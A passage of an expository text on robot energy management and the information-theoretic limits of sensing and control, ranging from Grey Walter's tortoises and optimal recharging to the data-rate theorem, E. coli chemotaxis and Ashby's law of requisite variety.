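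Holland knows of no record of the full cycle running with complete success. Walter wrote that most of the creatures, left alone, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the original hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charging system to its replacement. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a page on David Buckley's website, likewise finds no record of the gain mechanism working. It adds that nobody saw the effect in a restored tortoise from the 1951 batch, and that the replicas have not achieved it either, though they may need only fine adjustment of the relays and the room lighting.

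The same page reprints a different explanation, which K. H. Fletcher published in 1951. He wrote that a weak battery could not drive the steering motor, so the tortoise failed to turn away from the lamp even if the relay had tripped. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* raises the possibility that Fletcher saw the effect and guessed at the cause. If he did, a low battery may have kept the tortoise heading for the lamp, though not for the reason its designer intended. Running one tortoise at the hutch many times with full and flat batteries, while recording the first relay, would show whether the effect occurs and whether the relay causes it.

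### The fungus-eater's choice

Walter's tortoise had nothing to do except explore and refuel. Toda's fungus-eater has a job, so each meal costs it some work.

In Toda and Miyamae's game, described earlier, fungus and uranium always appeared together, and the best rule was simple. Nakahara and Toda (1964), in *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4*, solved a harder version. Each junction has a fungus with probability $f$ and, independently, a lump of uranium with probability $u$. The robot has to choose only when both appear, on different branches. Its best choice then depends on its store of fuel $x$, measured as the number of junctions it can still reach, and on how many more fungi it needs to last until the fixed end of its life.

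Suppose it needs exactly one more, with nothing left over, and that a fungus supplies $a$ units of fuel. It should eat as long as

$$(1-f)^{x-1} \geq \frac{1-u}{u(a-1)}.$$

The left side is the chance that the robot will starve before it meets another fungus if it passes this one up. With $u = 0.5$ and $a = 3$, the right side is one half. If fungi appear at 40 per cent of junctions, the robot should eat when its store is 2 or less and take the uranium when it is 3 or more. If they appear at only 20 per cent, it should eat when its store is 4 or less. No single threshold is therefore right in both worlds. When the robot needs several more fungi, the algebra becomes unmanageable, so Nakahara and Toda used a computer to find the thresholds.

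People seem to use thresholds too. Toda and Miyamae had students at Hokkaido University play the simpler game, starting with 15 units of fuel and without knowing when it would end. In most conditions, the students chose fungus much less often once their store rose above about 5 units, and many of them kept to a steady critical level. Toda and Miyamae then worked out that a constant critical level is the best kind of rule if the game has the same chance of ending at every step. They had not yet calculated the best level, so the experiment supports the form of the students' rule but gives little evidence about whether they chose the right level. Where fungi were so scarce that the best rule was never to eat, the students ate anyway. Toda and Miyamae suggest, plausibly, that they did so because it is boring to starve early and watch everybody else play.

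Wawerla has two objections to the fungus-eater as a model for real robots. Its stomach has no upper limit, so it could gather all the fungi it will ever need and then never forage again. It also has no reason to hurry, because a kilogram of ore collected tomorrow is worth as much as a kilogram collected today.

### The basic cycle

A battery holds a limited amount of energy, so a robot has to keep returning to refuel. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, called the sequence of working, finding fuel and refuelling the robot's *basic cycle*. Wawerla describes the cycle as a loop on a graph of the robot's energy against its earnings. Working earns money and uses energy. Searching for fuel uses energy and earns nothing, and refuelling restores energy, sometimes at a price. The loop need not close, since a robot that makes a profit starts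 each round richer than the last. But if it starts each round with a little less energy than the one before, it is heading for a flat battery, even though each trip looks like a success.

McFarland and Spier gave their robots a *cue-and-deficit* rule for choosing between working and refuelling. For each activity, the robot multiplies the deficit (how far it has fallen behind on that activity) by the cue (how strongly its sensors indicate an opportunity for it). It then does the activity with the higher product.

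Suppose the robot's work deficit is 30 and its work cue is 0.5, for a product of 15. Its energy deficit is 60, but the charger is far away and its energy cue is only 0.2, for a product of 12, so it keeps working. If it passes close to the charger and the energy cue rises to 0.5, the product becomes 30 and it stops to recharge. The opportunism in the paper's title is this refuelling early when it is convenient, which a robot with a fixed threshold would not do.

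The rule fails when the charger is out of sight, because a cue of zero makes the product zero however low the battery is. Spier's remedy was an *ambient cue*, a small minimum value that represents the assumption that a charger exists somewhere. This value can be too small. With an ambient cue of 0.1 and deficits from 0 to 100, the energy product cannot exceed 10, so the robot in the example, with its work product of 15, would keep working until its battery ran out. The rule does not guarantee that the robot will turn back while it can still reach the charger.

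The robots operated in an arena that the computer scientist Luc Steels built in Brussels with McFarland's help. A blue light marked the charging station. Boxes with lamps on top drew on the same fixed supply of electricity, and a robot could reduce a box's consumption for a while by bumping into it. This was the robots' work, and it left more electricity for charging.

In simulations, Spier and McFarland found that cue-and-deficit did very well against four other rules, only one of which beat it, in one type of environment. Wawerla was less impressed by the same graphs, noting that this rival rule did about as well generally and that simply going to the nearest resource did remarkably well for such a crude rule. Wawerla and Vaughan add that cue-and-deficit responds only to the present, so it doesn't account for what the agent loses by switching between activities.

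### When later work is worth less

Wawerla and Vaughan discount future rewards to account for the losses from switching and for the lack of urgency in Toda's account. Each second of work earns one unit of reward multiplied by $\beta^t$, where $t$ is the time in seconds since the start and $\beta$ is slightly less than one. In their main example $\beta$ is 0.9997, so the reward for a second of work halves about every 38 minutes. A robot clearing rubble after an earthquake would have a lower $\beta$ than one surveying rocks on Mars, because its work is more urgent.

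They ask when the robot should stop working and how long it should then charge. Under their assumptions, only two stopping points make sense. The robot can work until it has just enough energy to get back to the charger, or it can work until the battery is empty and never go back. Leaving earlier would postpone work that is worth more now.

The answer on charging is more surprising. Most roboticists had assumed that a robot should fill its battery at every visit. If $\tau_r$ is the time spent charging, $\tau_d$ the travel time each way, $\tau_w$ the working time that the charge allows and $T$ the length of the whole cycle, then a robot that starts with an empty battery and repeats the cycle for ever earns

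$$R(\tau_r) = \frac{\beta^{\tau_r + \tau_d}\,(\beta^{\tau_w} - 1)}{(1 - \beta^{T})\ln \beta}.$$

A longer charge increases $\tau_w$, which raises the reward from each working period, but it also delays that period and every later one. For the small robot from the first section, whose charger is 85 seconds from its work, the formula gives a best charging time of 1,219 seconds, or about 20 minutes, whereas a full charge takes 84 minutes. In simulation the best time was 1,170 seconds, about 4 per cent below the prediction. By the same formula, a full charge earns only about 55 per cent of the best possible reward.

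A bigger charge still gives a higher duty cycle. The robot works for 32 per cent of each cycle if it charges fully and 27 per cent if it stops charging at the best time. It earns more with the shorter charge because it does its work sooner. For a job that it will do only once, the best charge is longer, about 48 minutes, because there are no later rounds to delay.

If the discounting is steep enough, the robot should never recharge. The trip home uses energy that it could spend on work now, and the work after recharging may be worth almost nothing. For this robot, the threshold is $\beta = 0.9979$, at which work loses half its value every five and a half minutes. In a rescue, the robot should therefore work until it runs out of energy. Because this kind of discounting works the same way from every starting point, a robot that should recharge once should recharge every time.

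The simulation assumed that charging was linear, that docking always succeeded, and that the robot knew its rates of consumption in advance. Real batteries generally charge more slowly as they fill, which would favour stopping the charge even earlier. An unreliable dock would favour charging for longer, since every visit would carry a risk. In an earlier study of a surveying task, Wawerla and Vaughan found that an adaptive threshold produced more work than a fixed one. A method borrowed from foraging theory, which maximises the average rate of energy intake, beat both by a large margin.

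### Gambling to survive

So far the robot has known what each choice will bring. When it does not, a change in its energy reserves can reverse its preference between two options that are equally good on average.

Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food by nightfall to survive until morning. It can feed at a place that always yields 8 units, or at one that yields 0 or 16 with equal probability. Both average 8. The animal should gamble, because it will die if it gets only 8 units, and the gamble gives it an even chance of surviving. If it had 4 units in reserve, it would need only 6 more. It should then take the certain 8 units, which would be enough to survive, because the gamble would still kill it half the time.

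The *energy budget rule* generalises this: avoid risk when you expect to meet your needs, and seek it when you don't. Wawerla sets out the usual derivation, from the ecologist David Stephens. If the day's intake is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the animal needs $R$, then

$$P(\text{survive}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With a need of 10 and a mean of 8, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 4 raises the chance of survival from 2 to 31 per cent. With a mean of 12, the same change lowers it from 98 to 69 per cent. The model checks the animal's reserves only at dusk, so it counts an animal as alive even if it ran out of energy at noon and recovered on paper by evening.

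The same reasoning applies to the robot from the previous section, which was 200 metres from its charger with 15,000 joules left, enough for 150 metres. The known route is certain to fail, so if there is a 120-metre short cut through a door that is open half the time, the robot should try the door. With 21,000 joules it should take the known route, because a trip to a closed door would leave it stranded.

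Animals follow the rule only some of the time. In 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues started the field with an experiment that offered yellow-eyed juncos a choice between a steady supply of seeds and a variable one with the same average. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the birds preferred the steady supply when their energy budget was high and the variable one when it was low. *Intersection of effort and risk* notes that juncos turned to the variable seeds when the temperature fell and they burned more energy, though it also cites a conflicting study. It describes a similar effect in rats, where those that had to push a heavier running wheel preferred variable rewards.

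Other results fit less well. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in risky patches when the next patch was close. When it was far away, making food harder to get, they became indifferent to risk. This change was in the predicted direction, but the rats did not come to prefer risk. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, preferences changed in the opposite direction. The mice chose equally between a safe and a risky supply of sugar solution when they had enough to eat and drink, but avoided the risky one when they were short of food or water.

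Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) reviewed three decades of such work in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm*. Most studies had failed to find the predicted switch, even though journals probably favour positive results. The proportion of failures had also grown over time. Kacelnik and El Mouden thought no one should have expected the early experiments to support the rule, because its predictions assumed that the animals knew all the odds.

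Part of the trouble may be that a hungry animal in a laboratory is not necessarily on course to starve. The rule depends on what the animal expects to have by nightfall, and a mouse that has missed a meal may have good reason to expect another. As the mouse study acknowledges, its result refutes the rule only if a negative energy budget means the same thing as deprivation. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* proposes a gradual version of the rule, in which the strength of the preference varies with the budget. An animal that is very well off or almost certain to starve should hardly care about risk. In the example above, an animal with 10 units in reserve survives whichever place it chooses, and one that needs more than 16 dies at either. Finding no preference therefore doesn't contradict the theory unless the experimenter knows how close the animals were to starving.

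## Working out what the sensors can tell the agent

A robot can reliably return to its charger before its battery runs out only if it can find out how much charge it has left and how far away the charger is. Its sensors may have too short a range, too much noise or too low an information rate, and fixing one of these problems seldom helps with the others.

A sensor's *range* is the span of conditions over which its readings change. A distance sensor with a range of two metres gives the same reading for a wall at three metres as for a wall at five, however many readings it takes. Animals often extend their sensory range by responding to the logarithm of a stimulus. *Logarithmic coding leads to adaptive stabilization in the presence of sensorimotor delays* finds this kind of response in danionella, a small fish that uses vision to regulate its swimming speed. Logarithmic sensing gives coarser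 detail at the top of the range. A sensor can cover stimuli from 1 to 1,000 in 30 equal logarithmic steps, but each step is a rise of 26 per cent, so the sensor will usually miss a change from 800 to 850.

*Noise* is variation in the readings caused by something other than the quantity of interest. The dirt sensor in the first section gave the wrong side of the room one time in ten, so it supplied 0.53 bits. If the robot takes three readings and uses the majority answer, it will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, which raises the information to about 0.82 bits. But three readings take three times as long, and the calculation assumes that their errors are independent. If a smear on the lens caused the first error, it will probably cause errors in the next two readings as well.

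The *information rate* is the number of bits that a sensor supplies per second. A sensor that supplies 0.53 bits per reading and takes two readings a second supplies at most 1.06 bits a second, and less if each reading partly repeats the last. The rate matters most when the world keeps changing, because old readings then lose their value.

### The most that sensing can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much any measurement can help. They judge control by how far it reduces the entropy of the thing under control, or in other words how far it narrows down that thing's possible states. If $X$ is the state before the agent acts and $C$ is the state of the controller after its measurement, then

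$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \leq \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the reduction that an agent achieves with sensing, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that a blind agent could achieve. Each bit of information about the state therefore lets the agent achieve a reduction at most one bit larger than the best blind agent could.

Suppose a robot has to make sure a lamp is off, and its only control is a button that toggles the lamp. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so its state has one bit of entropy. A blind robot can't change those odds, whether or not it presses the button, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is zero. A robot with a perfect light sensor presses the button only when the lamp is on. The lamp always ends up off, so its entropy falls by one bit, the amount of information the sensor supplied. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it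 supplies 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up on one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the reduction is 0.53 bits, again the most the bound allows.

Blind control, or acting without sensing, can also do well. A dial with four equally likely positions has two bits of entropy. If the dial turns freely and the robot can sense only whether it points to the upper or lower half, the robot gets one bit, which narrows the dial down to two positions. If the dial has an end stop, the robot can turn it left until it stops, which puts it in a known position without any sensing. A funnel-shaped dock helps robot vacuum cleaners in the same way by guiding them onto the contacts from slightly different starting points.

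In the proof, the system, the controller and their surroundings form a closed whole whose entropy stays constant. The system's entropy can therefore fall only if entropy moves into the surroundings, which blind control can also achieve, or if the controller uses the correlation that its measurement created. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains why $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ has to be the largest entropy reduction that blind control can achieve from any starting distribution. A reading narrows the set of states the agent considers possible, and a given action may work better on that narrower set.

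The bound resembles Ashby's law of requisite variety, which concerns an agent's stock of responses. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for good control. Even a robot that always leaves the lamp on removes the whole bit of entropy.

The bound also covers just one action, as *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes, whereas most agents have to keep correcting for disturbances. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, deal with the continuing case. They prove that an agent needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would rise at the moment when control stopped. For a faulty lamp that switches itself at random $\gamma$ times a second on average, keeping it off for a fraction $p$ of the time requires

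$$\dot I \geq (2p-1)\,\gamma \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p} \ \text{bits per second}.$$

If the lamp switches once a second, keeping it off 70 per cent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits a second, 90 per cent takes at least 2.5, and 99 per cent takes at least 6.5.

The controller that meets its target with the least information sometimes switches the lamp on by mistake. With a target of 70 per cent, it makes 0.43 such errors for every second that the lamp is off. A controller that never made this error would have to be certain of the lamp's state whenever it acted, which takes more information than the target requires.

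### The balanced stick

Some systems fall away from the desired state faster the further they have already gone. A stick balanced on a fingertip is the standard example. Treat it as a point mass at height $L$ above the finger, and let $\theta$ be its small tilt from upright. Gravity turns it with a torque of $mgL\theta$ and its resistance to turning is $mL^2$, so

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{L}\,\theta.$$

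Left alone, the tilt soon grows in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, with $\lambda = \sqrt{g/L}$.

The *data-rate theorem* gives the lowest information rate at which any agent can keep such a tilt from running away:

$$R > \frac{\lambda}{\ln 2} \ \text{bits per second}.$$

The tilt doubles every $\ln 2/\lambda$ seconds, and so does the agent's uncertainty about it. If the agent knows the tilt to within one degree, then after one doubling time it knows it only to within two. It needs one bit of information, identifying which half of that range the tilt is in, to know it to within one degree again. If the agent receives less than one bit per doubling time, its uncertainty grows until the stick falls, however skilfully the hand moves.

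For $L = 0.5$ metres, $\lambda$ is 4.4 per second, the tilt doubles every 0.16 seconds, and the agent needs at least 6.4 bits a second. For $L = 0.2$ metres, the tilt doubles every 0.10 seconds and the minimum is 10.1 bits a second. The agent needs more bits a second for a shorter stick because a shorter stick falls faster. Its resistance to turning shrinks with the square of its height, while the torque that tips it shrinks only in proportion to the height. Cutting the stick to a quarter of its height doubles the minimum rate.

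Engineers often state the theorem per sample. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), controlling a quantity that grows by a factor $A$ between samples requires more than $\log_2 A$ bits per sample. A camera that photographs the half-metre stick 100 times a second needs to send only 0.064 bits per picture on average, so it can send no message for most pictures.

The gaps between a sensor's messages also carry information. In *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019), the minimum rate for balancing a laboratory pendulum upside down was 10.56 bits a second, about the same as for a point mass at 18 centimetres. The pendulum stayed up on 8.66 bits a second of transmitted data. The sensor sent a message only when an event triggered one, so the timing of each message carried information as well as its content. This result is consistent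 with the theorem, because the minimum includes both kinds of information.

The theorem leaves out how steady the stick has to be and how much random disturbances shake it. The bound from Leighton and colleagues can supply both. If disturbances add $2D$ to the variance of the tilt every second, and the agent has to keep the typical deviation down to $\sigma$, then treating the tilt as a single growing quantity gives

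$$R \geq \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\lambda + \frac{D}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the disturbances alone would spread the tilt by one degree in a second, holding the half-metre stick to within about one degree takes at least 7.1 bits a second. Holding it to within a quarter of a degree takes at least 17.9 bits a second, so precision can require more information than stability does.

People do find short sticks harder to balance. *Instability and Information* (2015) reports that beginners kept a 56-centimetre stick up for 14 seconds on average, and for more than 100 seconds by their third day of practice. Times were far shorter with a 25-centimetre stick. A uniform stick behaves like a point mass at two thirds of its length, so the minimum information rates for the two sticks are 7.4 and 11.1 bits a second. A stick on a fingertip can fall forwards or sideways, and the rates for separate growing quantities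 add up, so the totals are about 15 and 22. The results fit the theorem but don't show that a lack of information made the sticks fall, since reaction delay also makes short sticks harder to balance.

### Which information is worth having

The small camera in the energy budget produces about 74 million bits a second, more than ten million times what balancing the half-metre stick requires, so almost everything in its pictures is useless for that task. The simplest way for an analyst to pick out the useful part is to keep only the distinctions that would change the agent's action.

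Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner meets one of eight equally likely objects: a wall, a chair leg, a sofa, a shoe, a cable, a sleeping dog, a curtain or a carpet fringe. Identifying the object takes three bits. But if the best action is to drive through the curtain and over the fringe, and to turn away from everything else, the robot only needs to tell these two groups apart, which takes 0.81 bits.

The computer scientist Daniel Polani calls the amount that remains *relevant information*. It is the least information about the state $S$ that the agent's action $A$ must carry if the agent is to do as well as possible:

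$$I_{\text{rel}} = \min_{\pi \ \text{optimal}} I(S;A).$$

The minimum matters because several behaviour rules may be equally good. If the cleaner turns left for three of the six obstacles and right for the other three, its action carries 1.56 bits. If either direction works equally well, it can always turn right, and its action then carries fewer bits. The analyst can also accept less than the best performance. If going round a curtain adds only a few seconds, the cleaner can turn away from all eight objects and needs no information about which one it has met.

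*Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) reaches a matching result for sensor design. For an agent without memory, which always responds to the same reading with the same action, the smallest adequate sensor makes exactly the distinctions that the behaviour rule makes. Such an agent cannot do some tasks, however good its sensor is. For example, a robot that has to visit both ends of a corridor must sometimes go left from the middle and sometimes right, depending on where it has already been. It needs one bit of memory to do this, because a better position sensor would not tell it where it has been.

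The information relevant to an agent can change during a task. A robot driving to a charger in the next room doesn't need to know which of the room's four corners the charger is in until it reaches the doorway, where it suddenly needs those two bits. *First-Person Perceptual Guidance Behavior Decomposition using Active Constraint Classification* (2017) describes a method that uses such jumps in required information to find a task's subgoals.

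A distinction can also become relevant when the agent's abilities change. Once someone fits the cleaner with an arm, it can pick up the shoe but should still leave the dog alone. This is a reason to sense somewhat more than the agent's current actions require, especially if the agent learns, but not to collect as much as possible. *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* (2010) gives a case where gathering the most information doesn't serve the agent's goals best. Sensing also uses energy that the agent could use for work.

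### Climbing on a hundredth of a bit

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* navigates using very little information. It swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It is too small to compare chemical concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares them over time. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it tends to run for longer, so it drifts up the gradient.

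Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, worked out the fastest possible drift for a given information rate. If $v_d$ is the drift speed, $v_0$ the swimming speed and $\dot I$ the information rate in bits per second, then

$$\frac{v_d}{v_0} \leq F \sqrt{\frac{\dot I \ln 2}{12 D_r}}.$$

$D_r$ measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. $F$ depends on how the cell tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information to climb twice as fast.

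To estimate the information rate, the researchers needed to know what a swimming cell encounters and how its internal signals respond. They tracked swimming cells to find out how the attractant concentration around each cell would change. They then held 442 cells in place, raised and lowered the attractant in small steps, and used fluorescence to follow the activity of an enzyme near the start of the cell's signalling pathway. They also recorded how much the enzyme's activity fluctuated by itself in 262 cells at a constant concentration. Finally, they measured drift speeds from more than 100,000 seconds of swimming in each of several gradients.

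In a gradient where the concentration rises by a factor of 2.7 every five millimetres, a cell gets about 0.009 bits a second by their figures, or one bit every two minutes. To be sure before each tumble whether conditions were improving, it would need about one bit a second. Yet the cells climbed the gradient at 66 per cent (standard error 5 points) of the highest speed possible with the information they had.

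The bacterium can manage on so little information because its task has no minimum rate of information. An agent that gets less than 6.4 bits a second about the half-metre stick will drop it, but a cell that gets less information climbs more slowly. Most of the cell's decisions can be only slightly better than chance, provided that it makes thousands of them.

The 66 per cent figure depends on what one compares the cell with. It measures how well the cell uses the information that reaches the enzyme, but much more is available outside the cell. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues calculated how much an ideal cell could learn from the molecules that strike its receptors. Real cells got about a hundredth of that or less in shallow gradients, and up to about a tenth in the steepest gradient. Noise inside the cell accounted for the loss.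 By the square-root rule, a hundredth of the information should mean a tenth of the speed. The 66 per cent figure also assumes that the cell must run and tumble. Leighton and colleagues allow any method of steering and find that even the best running and tumbling does markedly worse than ideal steering.

It is unclear why evolution has left the cell so far from the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that the cell has to work in both weak and strong backgrounds. It turns down its response when the background is strong, but its internal noise stays the same. Getting more information might also take more energy than it is worth. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, raises the possibility that cells don't need more information. He cites a model fitted to experiments in which performance varied by only a few per cent across a wide range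 of noise levels. He also notes that the new result rests mainly on information theory and wants detailed simulations of the cell's biochemistry to test it.

### Ten bits a second

The best-known estimate for people comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), in which Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements from many tasks and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. Their first example is a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. To explain the figure, Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing among them takes about 10 bits.

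People seem to take in information slowly even when their fingers don't limit them. In blindfold speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 4.9 bits a second. The idea of a roughly constant human rate goes back to the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that Hick found reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, and that Fitts found a similar regularity in aimed movements.

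The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye together about 1.6 billion. Only about one bit in a hundred million affects what the person does.

"About 10 bits a second" is a loose summary, since the same review lists 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figures also depend on how predictable we assume the material is. If every letter were equally likely, the typist's 10 characters would carry 47 bits, but typists slow down sharply when copying random letters.

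A stronger objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious signals. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. Stick balancing offers a rough check. If the simple model is about right, keeping a 56-centimetre stick up takes at least 15 bits a second, and people with three days' practice can do it for over a minute and a half while also holding their own bodies upright. That would put the total above 10 bits a second, although the stick alone doesn't show that the rate is vastly higher.

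Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the estimate can be low even though behaviour is rich because it counts only choices that change the outcome of the task. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes a few such choices a second, while practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the grip and the joints. Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so it is still unknown whether a faster stream of plans exists inside the brain.

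### Unused readings and hidden faults

A designer who ignores relevance may install sensors whose readings no action uses. The vacuum cleaner that identifies all eight objects and then turns away from six of them is a mild case, since it wastes only power and computing time. Zheng and Meister describe a more serious case, in which some retinal implants feed a video camera's signals into the surviving cells of a blind person's eye. They write that after decades of work, every patient was still legally blind. They would rather have a computer describe the scene in speech, because a person can use only a few bits of the visual information each second. Their diagnosis now looks too sweeping, because in a trial published in 2025, most patients with a newer implant called PRIMA, which also sends camera images into the retina, could read letters and words again.

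A sensor that degrades without obvious signs is more dangerous, because the agent keeps acting on its readings. Suppose the left-right dirt sensor gets so dirty that its readings become random. It still reports "left" and "right" about half the time each, just as it did when it worked. The entropy of its readings is still one bit, but their mutual information with the dirt's location has fallen from 0.53 bits to zero. The robot cannot detect the fault from these readings alone. It needs other evidence of where the dirt is, such as how much its brush picks up on each side.

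Sensors for rare events have a similar problem. The bumper in the first section was open in 99 readings out of 100, so a bumper stuck open looks normal nearly all the time. If one bumper in a thousand is stuck and the readings are independent, the robot needs about 690 open readings in a row before a stuck bumper is as likely as a working one. By then it may have been pushing against a chair for some time. A deliberate test is much faster. The robot can check its bumper against the dock every time it recharges, when it knows the switch should close. The designer can also reverse the switch, so current flows until a collision interrupts it. A broken wire then has the same effect as a collision, and the robot stops.

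## Working out what the effectors can do

An agent that knows what is wrong may still have no suitable response, or may have one but lack the strength to carry it out. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* addresses the first problem by giving the minimum number of different responses a regulator needs.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) derives the law of requisite variety from a two-player game. The first player represents the disturbance and picks a row of a table. The second represents the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the second player tries to get the same outcome every time.

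For example, a heater might have a knob that turns all the way round, with six positions numbered 0 to 5. Children keep knocking it forward from 0 by up to five steps. A robot has to return it to 0, but its gripper can only leave the knob alone or turn it back by two or four steps. The table shows where the knob ends up.

| Knocked forward by | Leave it | Turn back 2 | Turn back 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
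| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The robot can return the knob to 0 after an even knock, but after an odd knock the closest it can get is 1. Across even and odd knocks, the knob will therefore end up in at least two different positions, whatever the robot does.

Ashby's proof depends on one feature of this table, which is that no column contains the same outcome twice. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator must therefore use a new column for every row. When it runs out of columns, a second outcome has to appear. With $r$ rows and $c$ columns there are at least $r/c$ outcomes, here $6/3 = 2$. If we measure each variety $V$ as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction:

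$$V_E \geq V_D - V_R,$$

where $D$ is the disturbance, $R$ the response and $E$ the outcome. For the knob, $2.58 - 1.58 = 1$ bit. Ashby's slogan was that "only variety can destroy variety". He stressed that the law owes nothing to experiment, so no new device can overturn it, any more than a new device could arrange three objects in a square.

### The entropy form and its conditions

Disturbances are seldom equally likely, and a regulator may not respond to them consistently. Ashby's entropy form allows for both:

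$$H(E) \geq H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R) - K.$$

$H(R \mid D)$ is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. It is zero if the robot always meets the same knock with the same turn. If the robot turns the knob at random, $H(R \mid D)$ equals $H(R)$, the two terms cancel, and having three responses doesn't help it. The difference $H(R) - H(R \mid D)$ is the mutual information between response and disturbance, so a response can cancel no more variety than the information it carries about the disturbance. This limit is closely related to Touchette and Lloyd's bound on sensing.

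The constant $K$ covers tables that break the rule about columns. Without it, the proof holds only if the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance for any given response. The outcome is often less uncertain, because the world absorbs some of the disturbance on its own. Suppose the heater is off at both 0 and 1, low at 2 and 3, and high at 4 and 5. Each heat setting now appears twice in every column, so $K$ is one bit and the minimum falls to $2.58 - 1.58 - 1 = 0$. The robot can keep the heater off every time with the same three responses.

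Ashby's examples of the two kinds of protection were a tortoise, whose shell makes all sorts of bites and blows nearly harmless, and an unarmoured fencer, who has to watch for each thrust and parry it. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) uses the same inequality and treats $K$ as buffering. A designer can often add buffering more easily than new responses. For example, a strip of foam round a vacuum cleaner absorbs many collisions without drawing any current.

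### Disturbances that do not matter

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the common version of the law, which demands at least as many responses as there are disturbances, because it leaves out $K$. Its example is a bacterium, which copes with food, poisons and much else by making random movements either more or less often. The general point is right, but the example supports it less than it seems to, because the bacterium acts repeatedly, and ten choices between two actions already make 1,024 different sequences.

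*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) defines the environment as the set of states that need different responses, so two states that call for the same response count as one. The six knocks to the heater then count as three, and three responses are enough. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) gives the example of a robot that catches baseballs, which must allow for the ball's mass, position and path but can ignore the vibrations of the ball's atoms.

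*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) observes that the law's results depend heavily on how disturbances are counted. This seems to merit more attention than it gets, because an analyst who merges disturbances that need the same response must already know which response suits which disturbance, which leaves less to learn from the law. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe the match as necessary but not sufficient, so the law is more useful for ruling out a design than for showing that it can work. For example, a robot with all three turns available can still choose the wrong one.

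The law can also be used in reverse, to infer something about an agent's world from its responses. Ashby set an exercise about a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Those orders carry at most about 6.3 bits a second. If they are normally enough to keep the ship safe, then the variety in gusts, traffic and shoals that needs separate responses cannot normally exceed 6.3 bits a second either.

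Counting responses in this way ignores their strength. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam partly address this by requiring the agent's variety to match its environment's at every scale. An army of ants may have more fine-grained variety than its environment requires, but it can move a large object only if many ants pull together, which means giving up some of their separate movements. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) extends "requisite variety" to include physical power and how often a system can intervene. Keeping force separate is clearer, because for some systems we can calculate exactly how much force is enough.

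### When the hand is too weak

The stick balanced on a fingertip is one of them. The finger catches the stick by accelerating in the direction in which it leans. If $u$ is the finger's acceleration, the equation for a small tilt becomes

$$\ddot\theta = \lambda^2\left(\theta - \frac{u}{g}\right).$$

The tilt alone does not tell us whether the stick is recoverable, since a stick that is already swinging back is in less trouble than one that is still falling. The quantity to watch is $z = \theta + \dot\theta/\lambda$, the tilt plus the tilt rate over $\lambda$. Differentiating it gives

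$$\dot z = \lambda\left(z - \frac{u}{g}\right).$$

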